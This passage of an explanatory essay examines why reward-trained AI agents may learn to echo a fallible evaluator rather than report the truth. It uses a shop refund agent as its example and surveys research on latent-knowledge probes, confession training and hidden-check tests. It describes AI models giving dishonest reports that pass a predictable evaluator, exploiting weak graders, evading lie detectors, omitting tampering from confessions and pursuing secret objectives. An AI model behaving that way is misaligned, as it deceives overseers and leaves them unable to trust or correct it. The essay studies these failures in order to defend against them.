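where *c* is a constant for the given environment. Once *cδ* is less than one half, the agent gives the true answer more probability than all the others combined, and its best guess is correct.

This proof covers only agents whose answers don't affect the facts that decide their reward, so it doesn't apply to a refund agent that writes the returns log and then reports on it.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even in an agent that makes mistakes, because its best guess is the answer it expects to bring the largest reward. The shop can reward true reports about refund entries, which a program can check. For many other reports, the shop can only reward agreement with an evaluator who may be wrong.

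### When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable

Suppose a manager grades the agent's reports about returned kettles by reading the log, where a warehouse worker has entered some false returns. The agent can often detect these from the parcel's weight, which the manager never looks at. For one parcel, the agent puts the chance of an empty box at 90 percent, but it can be certain that the manager will accept "the kettle came back". The agent gets the full reward for that answer and nothing for reporting that the box is probably empty.

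Theorem 5.1 generalizes this case. If the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict ever differs from its best guess about the truth during training, every agent that maximizes expected reward is dishonest.

The mistakes have to be predictable. If the manager examined the right evidence but clicked the wrong button at random 5 percent of the time, an agent that knew the truth would earn the reward 95 percent of the time by telling it and only 5 percent of the time by giving the opposite answer.

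An agent counts as dishonest here if it gives even one dishonest answer. An agent that matches the manager's verdict would still tell the truth wherever the manager was right. The theorem also applies only to agents that do as well as possible in training. If the manager made predictable mistakes on 1 percent of the questions, a simulator would earn the reward every time, while an honest agent with perfect knowledge would earn it 99 percent of the time. A real model might not learn to exploit such a small difference, though training would still favor doing so.

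### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The shop could remove this incentive by training the agent only on parcels that staff had opened. Theorem 5.2 shows why that might not be enough. Let *d* be the agent's answer, *b* its best guess and *e* the evaluator's verdict. We can then write two possible goals for the agent:

- honesty: 1 if *d* = *b*, and 0 otherwise
- evaluation simulation: 1 if *d* = *e*, and 0 otherwise

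If *b* and *e* are the same throughout training, both goals lead to the same answers and reward. A training method that doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another may therefore produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes on cases outside training, the simulator will repeat them, so the two agents will give different answers in those cases.

The theorem gives no probability that training will produce the simulator, and it would hold whether this happened 99 percent of the time or once in a million. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Much of the conclusion is therefore already in the assumption. Beyond that, the proof shows that correct feedback can't justify ruling out the simulator, so developers who want to rule it out need other evidence.

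The assumption that the evaluator errs outside training is realistic for most evaluators, but how much it matters depends on where the errors are. A model that simulates a reliable database check would report refund entries correctly, whereas one that simulates a person reading a falsified log would get returns wrong.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world in terms of the same facts. An advanced system might describe it in terms of different facts, which would make an honest answer harder even to define. If there is no fact about whether the customer was treated fairly, their theorems don't cover that question either.

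### Might training favor the honest model?

Training methods may favor some models over others that would score equally well. An honest model might be simpler because it doesn't have to keep track of what an evaluator believes. But most of a language model's training has already gone into predicting what people write, so imitating an evaluator could be easier than learning to report its own internal information.

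Commenters disagree about this in a LessWrong discussion, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*. One argues that training mostly strengthens patterns of behavior a language model has already learned from text, including an honest person's. If training strengthened the honest pattern enough, the commenter argues, a few wrong rewards would do little harm.

Another commenter replies that the errors in this problem are biased rather than random, because training rewards predicting the evaluator even when the evaluator is wrong, but rewards the truth only when the evaluator is right. Honesty would therefore have to start with an advantage and keep it. With perfect feedback, both would earn the same reward, so training still wouldn't favor honesty.

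A third suggestion is to make evaluators harder to predict. If the refund agent doesn't know whether a manager will read the log, weigh the parcel or open the box, it can't reliably guess which false report will pass. Reporting what it believes may then be easier. This works only if some of the possible checks would catch a false report.

Developers could also use evidence from inside the model, which Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover because it concerns only feedback on behavior. If they could measure what the model believed, they could reward answers that matched its beliefs. But the model could learn to fool an imperfect measurement. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training against a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Deception fell when the detector caught a high share of lies, the model learned from responses it hadn't just generated, and a strong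 penalty kept it close to its original behavior.

### Finding the truth in a model that gives false answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether internal evidence carries over to harder questions. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, so the model accepted 41 + 22 = 73 when his name appeared. They trained eight base models separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 quirky models.

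The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity for Alice's easy questions. This training was ambiguous in the same way as the engineer's, because Alice's answers were correct and a probe could learn to detect either the truth or whatever the model was about to answer. Bob's hard questions made it possible to tell which of the two a probe had learned.

The best probing method had an AUROC of 0.79 on those questions. The average was 0.53 for probes that learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained with correct labels on Alice's hard questions, so the best method recovered about three-quarters of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89 percent.

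Ambiguous training can thus produce probes that follow the truth, but it mattered which of the model's successive processing layers the probes read. Those on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's false answer. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer with a rule that used only results on the training questions. But they devised the rule after seeing that middle layers worked better, and a developer without answers to the hard questions couldn't confirm that the rule had picked the right layer.

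The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and they learned Bob's errors only after most of their training. The truth remained almost as easy to extract for Bob's questions as for Alice's, but most of the experiments changed only a small part of each model. When the researchers retrained whole models, the best method's recovery fell from 76 to 69 percent. The truth might be harder to extract from a model that had learned to imitate its evaluator throughout training.

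### Learning to admit small mistakes

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on several kinds of dishonest model. The best ones included prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples of not deceiving people, neither of which relies on evidence from inside the model.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested how far such training generalizes. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two conversations about each. In one, the model answered correctly and confirmed its answer when asked. In the other, it answered incorrectly and then admitted that its answer was false.

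The researchers tested the trained model on four much longer tasks, where the prompt contained a secret objective and instructions not to reveal it. In one task, the model had to arrange a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. The researchers then questioned the model about its objectives.

The F1 score for detection combines the share of secret objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, and a perfect score is 1. The trained model scored 0.98. The original model scored 0 because it never admitted having a secret objective. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

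Two variations help explain how honesty carried over so far from quiz questions. When Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit wrong answers they had written for it, without training it to produce those answers, it no longer revealed any details of its secret objectives. The other variation used very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to give the verdict in the answer key mostly removed the benefit, but training it to give the verdict that matched its own belief restored much of it, even though that verdict was false.

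For the shop, this suggests rewarding reports about things the agent can know. If the agent believes a refund went through, training it to report otherwise may teach it to give the answer that will be marked correct instead of what it believes.

The secret objectives were easier to report than many hidden results because they were written in the prompt, so the model could reveal one without working out anything about the world. Training also made the model less obedient in general. It followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent, so some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep a secret. Although the training made the model more open about its secret objectives, it still pursued them about as successfully as before.

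### Rewarding confessions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a related method for a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a message asks it to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and note any uncertainties. Another model grades this confession only for honesty, and the grade doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

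OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from its training and tended to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if it broke them in half the cases and 44 percent if it broke them in a tenth. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to the model's confusion, such as not realizing it had made a mistake.

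In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored higher even as they became less accurate. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all its violations. If it had fully exploited the grader's predictable mistakes, it would have done so in its confessions too. In this small experiment, honest confessions were apparently easier to learn than dishonest ones. OpenAI suggests this is because a true account is easier to support with evidence than an invented one.

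The LessWrong discussion includes a counterexample. Suppose the model has subtly tampered with a measurement, and the grader has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing. If the model confesses, there is a 5 percent chance that the grader will misunderstand and mark the confession as wrong. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by admitting a few minor faults and leaving out the tampering. The penalty for the omission would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a confession marked wrong before confessing became the better choice.

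The commenter proposes a bonus for the most serious fault that the model accurately confesses. In this example, a bonus of about 5 percent of the possible loss would be enough, because the grader would usually understand the confession. One of the method's researchers replied that they were already working on heavy penalties for omissions and on giving the grader more computing power than the model.

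Other designs build the honest reporter into the model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona that reports on the model's internal states and can draw on them to do so.

### What happens on harder and stranger tasks

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested ways of getting true answers from Llama 3.1 models with either no correct labels or labels only for a much easier task. They looked for conditions in which these methods fail. For example, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge solutions to school mathematics problems.

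When the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the solution's punctuation or tense usually had much less effect. Something similar could happen at the shop if the agent's notes included a manager's belief that the kettle had come back.

Another test used statements by politicians and others that were labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy.

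Most methods also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99 percent of their training examples were safe. Only the probe trained on number comparisons, which didn't use those examples, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Honesty methods can therefore transfer well in one setting and poorly in another, and a developer can't predict from their success on one hard task whether they will work on the next.

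Another weakness of experiments on models trained to lie is that the models may not actually be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many such models don't meet this condition. Their companion post of the same name surveyed seven families of these models and, in most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If a model has no hidden belief, getting it to give the right answer doesn't show that it has become honest.

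Even on checkable tasks, rewarding good results doesn't necessarily reward honest reports. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied training in which a checker rewarded only valid attempts. The models' honesty rates first fell from 37–51 percent to 4–15 percent, then slowly recovered. Recovery depended on their success rate passing a threshold while they were still making frequent attempts. A developer who stopped training before honesty recovered could be left with a model that bluffed more than the original.

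### Answers that researchers hide and answers nobody has

In most of these experiments, the researchers simulate unknown answers by withholding the answers to some questions from the training method, then using those answers to score it. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't measure progress on questions that human experts can't answer, because they would have no correct answers to compare the results with.

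Testing on questions people can answer is a good way to reject a method. If a probe can't detect faulty solutions to school mathematics problems, the shop shouldn't trust it to detect a sophisticated fraud. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a method will work on questions people can't answer, because the test includes none of them. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, a method could fail without anyone noticing until the failure caused serious harm.

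Questions with no agreed answer need a different test, so Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would have scored the solutions, which were clearly right or wrong, near the extremes and the political claims near the middle. Every method that used no labels for the target task was about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. A refund agent with the same fault might be as confident in reporting that a customer was treated fairly as in reporting the amount of her refund.

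*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to recognize when the evidence was insufficient for a judgment. After training, the model correctly declined in all 40 cases where the prompt invited it to. But an untrained version given only instructions did so 75 to 85 percent of the time, so the paper doesn't present the result as clear evidence that the training worked. With no formal answer to check against, the test also depended on ratings, most of them from AI models, and a model could learn to imitate an evaluator's mistakes.

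### A test with hidden checks

The shop can test its refund agent by training it on reports that managers can check and secretly checking others. During training, managers would grade its reports against the log and payment records. Meanwhile, other staff would open a separate set of parcels and hide the results from the managers and the agent. The shop would then ask the agent about those parcels and compare its reports with the hidden results.

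The hidden set has to include cases that would fool the managers. Suppose it contains 1,000 parcels, and the log would lead managers to the wrong verdict on 50. One agent is a simulator that always predicts the managers' verdict, and the other is an honest agent that knows the truth 90 percent of the time.

| Parcels | Honest agent's correct reports | Simulator's correct reports |
|---|---|---|
| 950 that managers would judge correctly | 855 | 950 |
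| 50 that managers would misjudge | 45 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 950 |

The simulator has the better overall score, so a shop that looked only at the total would choose the wrong agent. The shop should report the 50 cases separately and use more of them if it can, because 50 perfect reports would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 6 percent.

The shop should also ask specific questions. Anthropic points out that a model can hide a lot without saying anything false. An agent has less room to do that when asked "Was there a kettle in the box?" than when asked "Was the return in order?"

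Some of the hidden cases should be of kinds the agent never saw in training. If staff trained the agent on empty boxes, they could test it on boxes containing a different customer's kettle. They could also make the cases harder in stages and see whether the agent becomes less honest. The shop has more reason to trust the agent's reports at the next stage if they have stayed accurate over several stages than if the agent has passed only one test.

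Developers can do the same with cheating by planting opportunities to cheat in ways an ordinary grader would miss. They can then reward confessions to some kinds of cheating and test whether the model confesses to others. As with other staged failures, the model may recognize the planted opportunities, and developers can plant opportunities only for the kinds of cheating they have thought of.

An agent could also pass the test by learning to be a better simulator, one that predicts what staff would conclude if they opened the box instead of what the log would lead a manager to believe. It would pass every hidden check because the staff who opened those boxes were right. If a customer had returned a fake kettle that fooled the staff, the simulator would report a genuine return even if it had recognized the fake. The shop could hire an expert to examine the kettles, but the same question would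 arise about fakes that fool the expert.

An agent that passes still deserves some trust. The shop could use its reports to decide which parcels to open, since a false report there would do little harm and staff would catch some of the mistakes. The shop would have much less reason to let the reports replace every inspection, especially for the kinds of return its own experts can't judge.
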